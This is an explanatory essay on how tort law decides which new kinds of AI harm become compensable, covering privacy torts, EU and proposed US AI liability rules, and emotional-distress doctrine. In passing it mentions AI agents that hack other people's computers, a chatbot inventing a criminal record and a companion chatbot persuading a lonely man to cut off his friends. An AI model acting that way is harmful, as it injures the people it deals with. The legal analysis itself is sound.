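# How tort law decides which new kinds of AI harm become compensable

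## What tort law means by a compensable harm

Tort law is the branch of civil law that lets people sue someone who has harmed them, either for money or for a court order to make that person stop. It covers road accidents, botched operations, exploding kettles, libel and smoke from a neighbour's factory. In the United States, tort is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case (lawyers call this "common law"). Legislatures have since added to it and in places cut it back. Ripstein, in *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, distinguishes tort from contract because people do not normally take on tort obligations voluntarily, and from criminal law because the state need not be a party to a tort case.

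A compensable harm is a setback for which tort law allows a claim for money. Many real and painful setbacks do not qualify, and some of the harms people fear from artificial intelligence may be among them. Lawyers know roughly what to argue about when a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. It is much less clear that anyone has suffered a harm in the legal sense if heavy use of AI leaves a whole population worse at telling true from false, or leaves nobody able to review and correct what an AI system does.

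### The elements of a tort

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes "legally cognizable harm to persons or property". Suppose a driver reads a message on his phone, runs a red light and hits a cyclist, breaking her wrist and wrecking her bicycle. She would most naturally sue for negligence, and to win she would have to prove four things.

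The cyclist must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The driver owed her a duty to take reasonable care, as every driver does towards other people on the road, and he breached it by using his phone. Causation has two parts. The collision would not have happened but for his carelessness, and the link between the two is direct enough that it is fair to hold him responsible, which usually means that he could reasonably have anticipated this sort of injury. The damage must be of a kind that courts recognise. If she proves all four, the court will try to put her back in the position she was in before the collision by awarding her the price of the bicycle, the hospital bill and a sum for pain, which is harder to calculate.

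If the police close the junction for the day and a café on the corner loses its takings, the café's claim against the driver will very probably fail, even though the driver was just as careless and the loss is real. This is because courts rarely allow a negligence claim for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's own body or property.

Some torts don't require carelessness. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if he took every reasonable precaution. Sharkey (2023) explains in *Dynamic Tort Law* that a driver would then have to pay even for accidents that happen despite careful driving, and could reduce that liability only by driving less often. Product liability applies the same idea to commercial sellers. If the car hit the cyclist because its brakes were defective when the maker sold it, the cyclist doesn't have to show that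 anyone at the factory was careless, only that the defect was there and caused her injury. Goldberg (2024), in *On Being a Nuisance*, describes private nuisance as a violation of someone's right to use and enjoy their property, for instance through fumes or noise. Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Intentional torts, such as battery, require the claimant to show that the defendant meant to do what he did.

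### Loss and legal injury

Suppose a woman owns the only bakery in a small town. A rival opens across the street and sells better bread for less, and within a year she has closed and lost her savings. She has no tort claim against him, even though he caused her loss, could foresee it, and may have hoped for it. She would have a claim for the same lost savings if he had driven her out of business by spreading a false story about mice in her flour.

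Lawyers call the first case *damnum absque injuria*, a loss without a legal injury. *Injuria* here means the violation of a right, not a physical wound. The baker had no right to her customers, but she did have a right that her rival not lie about her bread.

Continental civil codes distinguish compensable damage from mere loss more openly than the common law does. *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan 2026) describes two of these codes. The Italian code obliges a person to pay for "unjust damage", and Italian lawyers treat a loss as damage only if it infringes a right or injures a legally protected interest. The German code lists what it protects: life, limb, health, freedom, property "or some other right". Protected interests can be added over time. In Italy they were classically property, liberty, life and reputation, but courts have recognised others over the last sixty years. Consent can also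 make damage non-compensable. On Ramakrishnan's account, a landowner who agrees to a factory's fumes because she holds shares in the factory suffers damage to her land, but the damage is not unjust because she has waived the relevant right.

The common law has no such general clause, only named torts, each with its own conditions. Ramakrishnan calls these torts pigeonholes. To be compensated for a new kind of loss, a person must fit it into an existing tort, persuade a court to widen one or create another, or wait for a legislature to act.

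### Which interests courts protect most readily

Tort law ranks protected interests in a rough, unofficial order. The higher an interest ranks, the less badly a defendant has to behave before a claimant can win.

| Interest | Typical torts | Conduct that usually suffices in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Negligence, battery, product liability | Ordinary carelessness, or none if a defective product did the harm |
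| Property | Negligence, trespass, conversion (exercising control over another's goods) | Ordinary carelessness, and sometimes an innocent mistake |
| Reputation | Defamation | A false and damaging statement, with more fault needed if the claimant is a public figure |
| Privacy | Intrusion, disclosure of private facts | A highly offensive intrusion or disclosure, usually deliberate |
| Feelings | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Extreme and outrageous conduct; carelessness only in limited situations |
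| Money alone | Deceit | A lie on which the claimant relied; carelessness only in limited situations |

Interests in the middle of the table can rank fairly high in the doctrine and still produce very few verdicts. Defamation is a centuries-old tort, but to protect free speech, the US Supreme Court has since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) required public officials, and later public figures, to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Sharkey quotes figures, cited by Justice Neil Gorsuch in 2021, showing that trials over media publications, for defamation, privacy and related claims, fell from an average of 27 a year in the 1980s to three in 2017.

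*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* offers an explanation, from the defendant's side, of why emotional and economic harm come last in the table. How heavy a burden of compensation it is reasonable to impose on a defendant depends on facts such as average wealth, the availability of liability insurance, and whether a debtor who cannot pay faces prison or bankruptcy. On this view, scarcity helps to explain why negligence became the default rule, and why courts restricted liability even for negligence when the harm was economic or emotional. If that is right, part of the order in the table reflects what a society could afford when its courts settled the rules, and that order could loosen as the society grows richer or its insurers cover more.

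### Individual, collective and societal harm

Each of the six interests in the table belongs to somebody, but Nathalie Smuha, a law scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, has argued that AI can also damage interests that nobody holds alone. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Smuha starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, then asks whose interest it is.

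Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that works badly on people of colour. A man whom the police stop because the system misidentified him suffers an individual harm. The separate harms to everyone the system treats this way add up to a collective harm, though the victims may be strangers to one another. Smuha also identifies a societal harm, which is distinct from that total. Everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and the system sets back that interest. She makes the same argument about two other examples. Targeted manipulation of voters can damage the democratic process as well as the voters it deceives. Officials who rely on AI recommendations they cannot assess can weaken the rule of law, even for people whose own cases are decided correctly.

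The last category may not really be separate. If every citizen has an interest in living under equal treatment, the harm might just be a collective harm with a very large number of victims. The answer makes only a limited difference to tort law, because even if the harm is collective, a citizen whom no camera scanned has lost nothing that sets her apart from her neighbours, and a court would struggle to value her loss in money.

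Collective harm is mainly a practical problem for tort law, because each victim has a claim but it is difficult to bring thousands of them. Smuha describes three problems that tend to arise when the law relies on individuals to complain. People often do not know that an opaque system has harmed them, or cannot prove it (the knowledge gap problem). The harm to each person may be too small to justify the expense of a challenge (the threshold problem). Or people have consented to the practice in return for some benefit, even though it also affects third parties (the egocentrism problem). She proposes remedies drawn from environmental law that would not depend on anyone showing individual harm, including mandatory impact assessments, independent monitoring and rights to take part in public decisions. She is writing about EU law and looks to regulation to fill its gaps.

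### Redress or prevention

Whether tort law could cover a harm with no particular victim depends a good deal on one's view of its purpose, and American scholars have two leading views.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2020) argue in *Recognizing Wrongs* that tort law exists to give redress. Anyone mistreated in a way the law forbids is entitled to a means of acting against the wrongdoer. Each tort therefore pairs a duty not to injure others in a certain way with their right not to be injured in that way. Their central example is the 1928 New York case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*. A railway employee carelessly jostled a passenger, who dropped a package of explosives. The blast brought down heavy scales on Helen Palsgraf at the other end of the station. She sued the railroad and lost. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a claimant must sue for "a wrong personal to her", and that carelessness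 towards the passenger was not a wrong to a bystander whose injury nobody could have foreseen.

The rival answer is that tort law should prevent harm. Guido Calabresi, a judge and Yale law professor, argued from the 1960s that accident law should place losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented them at least expense. Sharkey's *Modern Tort Law*, a 2021 review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, defends this approach as the better guide to modern cases. Her main example is *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which the US Supreme Court considered whether firms that sold equipment to the Navy had to warn sailors about asbestos in parts that other firms supplied later. The majority thought they did, because the maker of the whole product will often be better placed to warn. Justice Gorsuch dissented, but Sharkey (2024) points out that he also asked who was best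 placed to warn, and chose the makers of the parts.

In their reply, *Thoroughly Modern Tort Theory* (2021), Goldberg and Zipursky treat that as evidence against her. They object that neither opinion did the analysis needed to identify the cheapest avoider, so the same test served both sides. They also point to lawsuits by fathers whose adult daughters came to believe, during a disputed kind of therapy, that their fathers had abused them. If the father is innocent, the therapist caused a serious and foreseeable harm and was well placed to avoid it. Yet most state appellate courts that have faced the question have found that the therapist owes him no duty of care. Someone on the prevention side could reasonably answer that the full harm includes what future patients lose if therapists grow timid, but counting that loss makes the test even harder for judges to apply.

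If tort is redress for wrongs, a harm that falls on no one in particular gives nobody a claim to damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a man who dynamites an ancient and beautiful cave that nobody will ever see. The man plausibly acts wrongly, but he wrongs no other person, so on the redress view nobody can sue him. Goldberg reasons similarly about public nuisance, which he regards as primarily an offence against the public. It becomes a tort only for a claimant who has suffered a "special injury". Without one, the fitting remedy is abatement, a court order to stop or clean up the nuisance (or pay for doing so), which vindicates the public's right but does not compensate anyone for a private wrong. On this view, a societal harm could still end up in court, but a citizen could not collect damages for it merely as a member of society. Ramakrishnan's own theory would not help her much either. It does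 not require that the defendant wronged the claimant, but it still requires that the damage infringed some right of hers.

Prevention theorists have no such difficulty in principle, since a harm is worth preventing whoever suffers it. In *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, Calabresi (2014) argues that an essential part of tort law would survive even without a direct relationship between injurer and victim, and he offers New Zealand as an example. That part is letting people make their own decisions at a price the community sets, which need not copy a market price and can reflect effects on third parties. On this view, a court or legislature could charge an AI company for damage to society at large. But the argument gives no special reason to use a lawsuit, since a tax, a fine or a safety rule might prevent the same harm at lower cost. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts*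 reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It treats tort as a system of repair, so injuries that nothing can repair fall outside it and call for direct regulation of risk.

The two camps also disagree about how a judge should treat a loss that no court has yet recognised. Goldberg and Zipursky want judges to work outward from principles already in the law. Calabresi replies that judges cannot tell when a private wrong has occurred without some view of tort's public purposes. In practice judges do some of both, as two cases that Sharkey compares show. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), researchers had turned cells from a patient's spleen into a commercial cell line, and he sued for conversion, the tort of taking control of another's goods. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a registrar had given away a man's valuable internet domain name, and he too sued for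 conversion under California law. Both courts considered the effect of liability on a useful activity, fairness to defendants who might be blameless, and whether to leave the matter to the legislature. Moore lost on that claim and Kremen won, though others had taken something valuable from each man without his consent. A claimant therefore has to show more than the loss itself before the law will accept a new kind of harm.

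## How courts and legislatures add a new harm to the list

In 1890 no American tort protected privacy as such, but by 1977 the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, set out four that did. Five developments in between each gave later claimants something they needed: a law review article, a lost case, a statute, a successful case and one professor's extensive sorting of the privacy cases.

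### Privacy, from refusal to recognition

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review* in December 1890. They objected to newspaper gossip and to new cameras that could photograph people without their cooperation. Existing torts covered neither, because true gossip is not defamation and a photographer standing in a public street is not trespassing.

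Warren and Brandeis argued that the principle they wanted to establish was already in the law under another label. English courts had stopped people from publishing private letters, and in 1849 a court stopped a printer from issuing a catalogue of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for themselves. Judges had mostly explained such decisions as protecting property. Warren and Brandeis replied that a letter-writer could block publication of even a worthless letter, so the law must be protecting something else, which they called an "inviolate personality". This named the harm and tied it to a legally protected interest. They also proposed limits, several of them borrowed from libel law. Under their proposal, people could not sue over the publication of matters of general interest, or of facts they had published themselves or agreed to let others publish.

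In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Company* (1902), New York's highest court ruled four to three against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had put on about 25,000 advertising posters without asking her. She said the humiliation had made her ill, and she asked for $15,000 and an order against further use of the picture. Chief Judge Alton Parker found no precedent for her claim and worried that a right covering portraits would also have to cover written descriptions and remarks about someone's looks or habits. He added that the legislature, unlike a court, could draw an arbitrary line, for instance by forbidding the use of a person's picture in advertising without consent.

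The legislature did almost exactly that the next year. The 1903 statute made it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and it let the person sue for damages and an injunction. It defined the wrong and the claimants narrowly enough to avoid the problem Parker had worried about. The drawback of that precision is that New York's courts have refused to go beyond the statute. In *Howell v. New York Post* (1993), a psychiatric patient sued a newspaper for printing a photograph of her in the hospital grounds, and she lost because news reporting is not advertising or trade.

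Georgia's Supreme Court accepted a common-law right of privacy in 1905, in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Company*. The insurer had run a newspaper advertisement with a photograph of Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, beside one of a sickly man in shabby clothes. The caption had Pavesich praising a policy he had never bought. Justice Andrew Cobb based the right on natural law and the state constitution's guarantee of liberty. He answered the objection that its limits would be hard to draw by noting that many established rights also have borderline cases.

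After *Pavesich*, claimants had a precedent but no agreed definition of invasion of privacy. Courts allowed quite different complaints to proceed, sometimes without settling on a name. In 1931, Kentucky's highest court let a man sue over a tapped telephone, a wrong that only later became known as "intrusion on seclusion". William Prosser, the leading American torts scholar of his time, wrote in 1941 that a single tort of invasion of privacy was emerging, but by 1955 he saw four distinct wrongs instead. His 1960 article "Privacy" sorted more than three hundred cases into them, and the second Restatement adopted his scheme in 1977.

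| Tort | The wrong | Main limits in the Restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Prying into someone's private space or affairs, for instance by eavesdropping | Intentional, and highly offensive to a reasonable person |
| Public disclosure of private facts | Giving publicity to true but private information | Highly offensive, and not of legitimate public concern |
| False light | Publicity that gives a false impression of someone | Highly offensive, and the publisher knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it |
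| Appropriation | Using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit | More than an incidental mention |

The Restatement also allows only living individuals to sue, and only over invasions of their own privacy, except in appropriation cases. Companies and the families of dead people therefore have no claim outside that exception. These limits made the torts manageable for judges, who could leave it to a jury to decide whether something was "highly offensive", but they also made the list hard to extend. The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Daniel Solove argued in 2010 that Prosser gave privacy law order and respectability but froze it in its 1960 form.

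### Abraham and White's thesis

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and G. Edward White see privacy as one example of a general pattern. In *Torts Without Names* (2019), they argue that new intangible harms, such as distress or stolen data, will become compensable only through specific, named torts or the expansion of existing ones. They do not expect courts to adopt a general principle that anyone who wrongfully causes a loss must pay for it.

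One account sets out four preconditions for a new tort, and a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on another. The most important is that people outside the legal system have come to see the conduct as wrong. Courts began to allow claims for pure emotional distress partly because psychiatry had made distress something a doctor could diagnose. Even then, they allowed these claims only against the worst behaviour.

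The second precondition is that courts can handle the claim. Judges want to know roughly which cases the new tort will cover and how to value the loss. Invasions of privacy and emotional distress were hard to value. Abraham and White suspect that judges accepted these claims anyway because the conduct had to be so blameworthy that the damages served partly as punishment.

A new tort is also less likely if a statute already deals with the problem, as the federal ban on housing discrimination does. There must be enough cases with enough money at stake to attract lawyers, because claimants' lawyers in the United States usually work for a share of the winnings, and the first case to establish a new tort costs far more to fight than later ones.

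Most of their evidence concerns an attempt to allow lawsuits that fit no named tort. In 1894 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that intentionally causing someone "temporal damage" (roughly, worldly loss) should be grounds for a lawsuit unless the defendant had a justification. For a while this approach looked promising. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), Minnesota's highest court let a barber sue a rich banker who had allegedly opened a rival barber shop purely to ruin him. The case resembles the bakery example from the previous section, except that the banker allegedly wasn't seeking a profit.

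Courts later moved cases like Tuttle's into a narrower tort, interference with prospective economic advantage. New York called Holmes's idea "prima facie tort" but limited it to cases where the defendant acted from malice alone, no other tort fits, and the claimant shows out-of-pocket loss. Abraham and White read the hundred most-cited New York cases that mention the doctrine and found two in which no other claim was available. They doubt that more than a dozen reported appeals nationwide have upheld liability on that basis alone.

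They then apply the four preconditions to harms that were new in 2019. For data breaches, they expect courts to compensate consumers for provable out-of-pocket loss or unusually severe distress, but not for ordinary worry and inconvenience, because each person's loss is small and hard to trace while the total could be ruinous. They expect courts to award nothing to the banks that reimburse fraudulent card charges, since the banks could have protected themselves by contract and the public feels no outrage on their behalf.

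The hacking itself would not count as an intrusion either, because nobody may ever have looked at a given person's file. But they predict that if the data become public, some courts will hold careless custodians of medical records or dating profiles liable, at first where a small group has suffered distinctive and severe harm. This would expand liability, since the existing disclosure tort requires intent. They leave open whether tort law will reach sexualised misconduct that stops short of assault or harassment, such as persistent unwelcome remarks. Their best guess at a workable rule is liability for repeating the conduct after the other person has objected.

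### How well the thesis holds up

English law reached a similar result to American law by a different route, which supports the thesis. In *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), brought by a mother and son whom prison officers had strip-searched on a visit, the House of Lords refused to create a general tort of invasion of privacy. A year later, the Lords extended the old action for breach of confidence so that the model Naomi Campbell could recover damages from a newspaper that had published details of her treatment for addiction. The extended action became a tort with its own name, misuse of private information.

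In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021) the High Court then held that this tort did not cover a retailer whose systems hackers had broken into, because the retailer had not itself misused anything. The judge also declined to add a duty of care in negligence, because data protection legislation already covered the matter. One could have predicted both rulings from Abraham and White's reasoning.

The record of prima facie tort is weaker evidence than it looks, because New York's three restrictions would have limited almost any claim, whatever its name. Abraham and White would reply that judges imposed the restrictions because the category was too open. That is plausible, because the doctrine began in labour disputes and never acquired a typical case.

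A harder problem is that the thesis is nearly true by definition. Its proponents concede that any claim that succeeds soon gets a name and so is no longer unnamed. They also treat new duties in negligence as, in effect, new torts. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), for example, thieves had used employees' personal data to file false tax returns, and Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employer owed its staff reasonable care in storing that data. The court called this ordinary negligence. If it was really a new tort, it is hard to see what decision could count against the thesis.

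Other scholars put much less weight on labels. Goudkamp's *New Torts* quotes the torts scholar John Fleming, who thought that a claimant who cannot find "a specific label" for the wrong could still win. Goudkamp adds that it is often unclear whether a court has created a tort or extended an old one, and he finds most of the reasons judges give, on either side, unconvincing. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, defended the common law's adaptability at a Senate hearing on AI agents in September 2026. But the hearing was mostly about AI systems that hack into other people's computers, and applying old principles to a new cause of damage is easier than accepting a new kind of damage.

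The thesis still holds up in its account of what judges ask for, which is probably the part that matters most for AI. Judges want a wrong they can describe in advance, a loss they can value and a limited set of people who can sue. Claims for a harm that cannot meet those demands will be hard to win, whether or not anyone has named the harm.

Legislatures can be less cautious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people compensation for "non-material damage" without defining the term. In 2023, in a case that followed the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency and the exposure of millions of people's data, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of future misuse can be damage if the claimant proves the fear is well founded. Abraham and White expected American courts not to compensate people for a similar fear.

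### The EU's list of product damage

Lawmakers more often write a closed list. The EU did so in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which replaces one from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market or into service after that date. As in American product liability, the claimant need not prove carelessness. Software, including AI systems, now counts as a product, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity does not.

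The list covers death or personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The drafters defined the limits of each.

Personal injury includes "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. The directive's preamble explains this as a condition that affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. Someone whose chatbot drives her into a diagnosable depression could therefore claim for it, while someone whom the same chatbot leaves miserable for a month probably could not. By relying on doctors to draw the line, the drafters did what American courts did when psychiatry made distress look provable. (Negligence law has its own, often stricter, rules on psychiatric injury.)

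Property damage excludes the defective product itself and anything the owner uses only for work. Data are also covered only if they are not used for professional purposes. If an update wipes a family's photographs, the family can recover the cost of restoring them, but if a free backup exists, they may have no loss to recover. A leak does not qualify because the data are still there, so victims have to rely on data protection law.

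The preamble also names some harms that do not trigger liability on their own, namely pure economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination. If a lender's faulty AI turns down a good applicant because of her ethnic origin, the directive does not cover that harm, though she may have a claim under discrimination law. Once one of the listed kinds of damage has occurred, the claimant can recover the financial losses that follow from it, and compensation for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim.

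In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have made it easier to prove damage that a country's fault-based law already compensated, including harm from discrimination or a breach of privacy where that law covered it, but it would have added no new kind of harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that the defendant's fault caused what the system did.

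In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The Product Liability Directive also makes proof easier, but only for the types of damage it lists. For most other AI harms, claimants depend on national rules of evidence or specific statutes.

### The definition of "harm" in the AI LEAD Act

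The fullest American attempt at such a list is in the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced on 29 September 2025. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill aims to classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for the harm they cause. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for selling a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. For each of these claims, the claimant must show "harm", which section 3(8) defines in five clauses.

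Clause (A) covers damage to property other than the AI system itself, as American product liability law ordinarily does. The clause is wider than the EU's version because it also protects business property, but it does not mention data. A claimant with a corrupted hard drive would have to argue that data are property or that the loss is a financial injury.

Clause (B) covers physical injury, illness and death, and nobody disputes that these belong on the list.

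Clause (C), which covers "financial or reputational injury", could change the law the most. If a defect in an AI traffic system closed the junction outside the café from the previous section, the owner's lost takings would count as harm even though the defect had not injured her or damaged her property. The developer would be left to argue that the defect was not a proximate cause, meaning one close enough to the loss to justify liability. Tort law has protected reputation for much longer, but defamation law requires proof of fault to protect free speech. The bill has no fault requirement of its own for a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone. Its findings state that Congress can regulate AI products "without implicating expressive speech", but defendants would challenge that in court.

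Clause (D) covers anguish, emotional distress and "distortion of a person's behavior", and ends with the words "highly offensive to a reasonable person", which come from the privacy torts. It is unclear whether those words qualify the whole clause. Courts could apply them to all three items, and ordinary distress would then not be enough. It is more natural to apply them only to distorted behaviour, since it is odd to call distress offensive. A claim for distress would then require neither a diagnosis nor outrageous conduct by the developer, which is far more generous than the EU directive or most state law.

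Distorted behaviour is the only item that does not clearly derive from an existing tort. The privacy torts depend on whether the defendant's conduct was highly offensive, whereas this clause seems to depend on an effect on the victim. It might cover a lonely man whom a companion chatbot persuades to cut off his friends, even if he is not ill, has lost no money and does not feel distressed. But almost any product that works by persuasion alters behaviour. The bill does not define distortion, which leaves judges without the kind of definition that Abraham and White think they need.

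Clause (E) adds loss of consortium (for example, losing the companionship and support of an injured spouse) and other losses that derive from the harms in the first four clauses.

| Harm | EU Product Liability Directive | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological harm | If medically recognised | Anguish and distress, apparently without a diagnosis |
| Property | Yes, unless used only for work | Yes, including business property |
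| Lost or corrupted data | Yes, unless used professionally | Not mentioned |
| Financial loss alone | No | Yes |
| Reputation | No | Yes |
| Distorted behaviour | No | If highly offensive to a reasonable person |
| Invasion of privacy | Not on its own | Not mentioned, though resulting distress would count |

Bexis (2025), who writes for product liability defence lawyers, groups financial injury, reputational injury and distorted behaviour together as "nontraditional harms". The label fits reputational injury less well, because tort law has protected reputation for centuries and only the combination with strict liability is new. Bexis also objects that, under the bill, breaking a safety regulation would automatically make a system defective, while complying with one would only count as evidence in the developer's favour. Under the EU directive, a breach only creates a presumption of defect,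 which the manufacturer can rebut.

Every harm on the bill's long list happens to someone in particular. The US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue, and the federal government could seek civil penalties, but a developer breaks the main liability rule only by causing harm "to the claimant". It is unclear whether companies could sue. Although the liability rule's heading refers to harm to a "business or consumer" and the bill defines a person to include corporations, the section on who may sue does not mention them. The bill's first finding is that AI systems shift decisions away from people, "often without direct human oversight", but its list of harms does not include the loss of that oversight.

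The remaining sections of *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025) would give claimants four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. They would leave stronger state protections in place. The act would also apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even over earlier harm, so a developer could owe damages for a kind of loss that was not compensable when it occurred.

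The bill has not become law. It went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, still showed that as the last action. Democrat Peter Welch, independent Angus King and Republican Marsha Blackburn joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker, which lists no votes. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

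Newer proposals have concentrated on AI agents. In October 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking. The bill addresses who is liable for a familiar kind of damage. Days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

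Another Hawley bill before Congress, cosponsored by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, covers a much broader list of AI harms but serves a different purpose. According to Roll Call, it would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which could include loss of control and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition or healthy labour markets. Evaluating a risk commits the government to far less than paying damages for it, and can be done without identifying a claimant.

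### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics that writes the Restatements, is also working on AI. Its Council approved the project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2024. The project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement because there are too few decided cases to restate. Principles are recommendations that courts and legislatures may ignore. The reporters, who draft the text, are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, whose theory of tort came up in the previous section. The published list of participants includes Goldberg, Zipursky, Sharkey and Abraham, along with lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Institute scheduled a meeting on a draft for 26 June 2026.

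The American Law Institute limits its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project to bodily injury and property damage, and leaves copyright, defamation and privacy to separate Restatement projects already under way. According to the project page, the Institute wants to keep the scope clear and avoid overlap, and will consider later whether AI needs more comprehensive treatment. The limit also fits the view of at least one of the project's reporters, Ramakrishnan, who in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* calls the common law of torts society's most general legal mechanism for governing "serious risks of physical injury".

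This caution is easy to defend, since the common law is most settled on physical harm and courts need help there soonest. But the most influential private drafting project on AI liability will probably do little for claimants whose harm is hardest to classify. A person whose only injury from an AI system is distress or lost money will have to rely on the Institute's existing Restatements on emotional and economic harm, which it finished before chatbots came into wide use.

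## Emotional and psychiatric harm without physical injury

Courts have long awarded damages for distress. A cyclist with a broken wrist can recover for her fear as well as her pain, and claimants can recover for distress caused by assault, false imprisonment or defamation even if nobody touched them. *Stand Alone Emotional Harm* (2024), a Jotwell review of a history by the Stanford torts scholar Robert Rabin, calls it a "canard" that tort law has limited itself to body and property. Recovery is harder when distress is the only injury and the defendant was merely careless.

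American courts usually treat claims for emotional harm without physical injury as a question of duty, which seems odd, since the doubt is about the damage. Open Casebook's *Duty*, a chapter in a free torts textbook, explains that courts do this because duty is a yes-or-no question that lets a judge end a case early, even if everything the claimant alleges is true. Judges have feared that claimants would fake distress or sue over trivial upsets, and that one careless act would lead to too many claims.

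### The impact rule and the zone of danger

In *Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896), New York's highest court rejected Annie Mitchell's claim for a miscarriage that followed a fright. She was waiting to board a streetcar in Rochester when the horses pulling another car swerved towards her, and she was standing between their heads by the time the driver stopped them. They never touched her, but she fainted and later miscarried. The judges reasoned that because she could not recover for fright, she could not recover for its physical effects. They also expected that allowing such claims would bring a flood of lawsuits over injuries that were easy to feign, with juries guessing at the damages.

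The impact rule let claimants recover for distress only if they had experienced some physical contact. Contact was a poor test of whether a claim was honest. In 1928 a Georgia court let a woman recover for humiliation because a circus horse had backed up to her seat and defecated in her lap, which counted as contact. New York abandoned the rule in 1961, but Grey's *The Future of Emotional Harm* (2015) still listed Georgia and Indiana among the states that kept a version of it.

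Other courts adopted the zone-of-danger rule. A claimant could recover without contact if the defendant's carelessness had put her at risk of physical harm and she had feared for her own safety. Mitchell would have won under this rule. Danger is easier to verify than distress, so the rule gives some protection against faked claims, but its main effect is to limit the number of claimants, because only a few people can be in the path of a car. Some states also required the distress to produce physical symptoms, to screen out invented and minor complaints.

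These filters can exclude people whose injury is not in dispute. In 2002 a school bus driver in Kansas left a sleeping four-year-old, Daniel Ware, on a bus in the district's parking lot. He woke up and set off on foot for the pharmacy where his mother worked before a relative found him. Months later he was still so frightened of the bus that he vomited when he heard about a field trip, and he was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. For the purposes of its motion, the preschool did not dispute the diagnosis or its cause. Grey reports that the Kansas courts threw the case out because there had been no impact and vomiting was not a physical injury. The appeal court defended the requirement of impact or physical injury as a safeguard against feigned distress.

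### Intentional infliction

Intentional infliction of emotional distress avoids this problem by focusing on the defendant's conduct. The American Law Institute recognised it as a separate tort in 1948. Four years later, in *State Rubbish Collectors Association v. Siliznoff*, California's Supreme Court allowed such a claim by a rubbish collector. Members of a trade association had threatened to beat him up and burn his truck unless he paid for taking over a customer. The court thought that conduct designed to terrify someone was better proof of his terror than a physical symptom.

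For the same reason, Grey explains, claimants usually do not need medical evidence of the severity or cause of their distress. They do have to show extreme and outrageous conduct, which the current Restatement defines as going "beyond the bounds of human decency". Because ordinary rudeness doesn't qualify and few defendants behave badly enough to be sued, the tort has never produced the flood of lawsuits that the *Mitchell* court expected, but it also offers little to victims of carelessness.

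### Dillon v. Legg and its retreat

The zone-of-danger rule barred a parent from recovering for distress if she watched from a safe place as a car hit her child. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), a driver had killed a small girl, Erin Dillon, as she crossed a road in front of her mother and sister. The trial judge let the sister's claim continue, since she might have been in danger herself, but dismissed the mother's because she had been standing a few yards further away. California's Supreme Court found that distinction indefensible by four votes to three. The majority held that courts had to sort true claims from false ones and could not reject them all just because some people might lie.

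To limit the number of claimants, the court asked whether the distress was foreseeable and offered three guidelines: whether the claimant was near the scene, whether she saw the accident herself or heard about it afterwards, and whether she was closely related to the victim. Because these were only guidelines, later courts could apply them more broadly.

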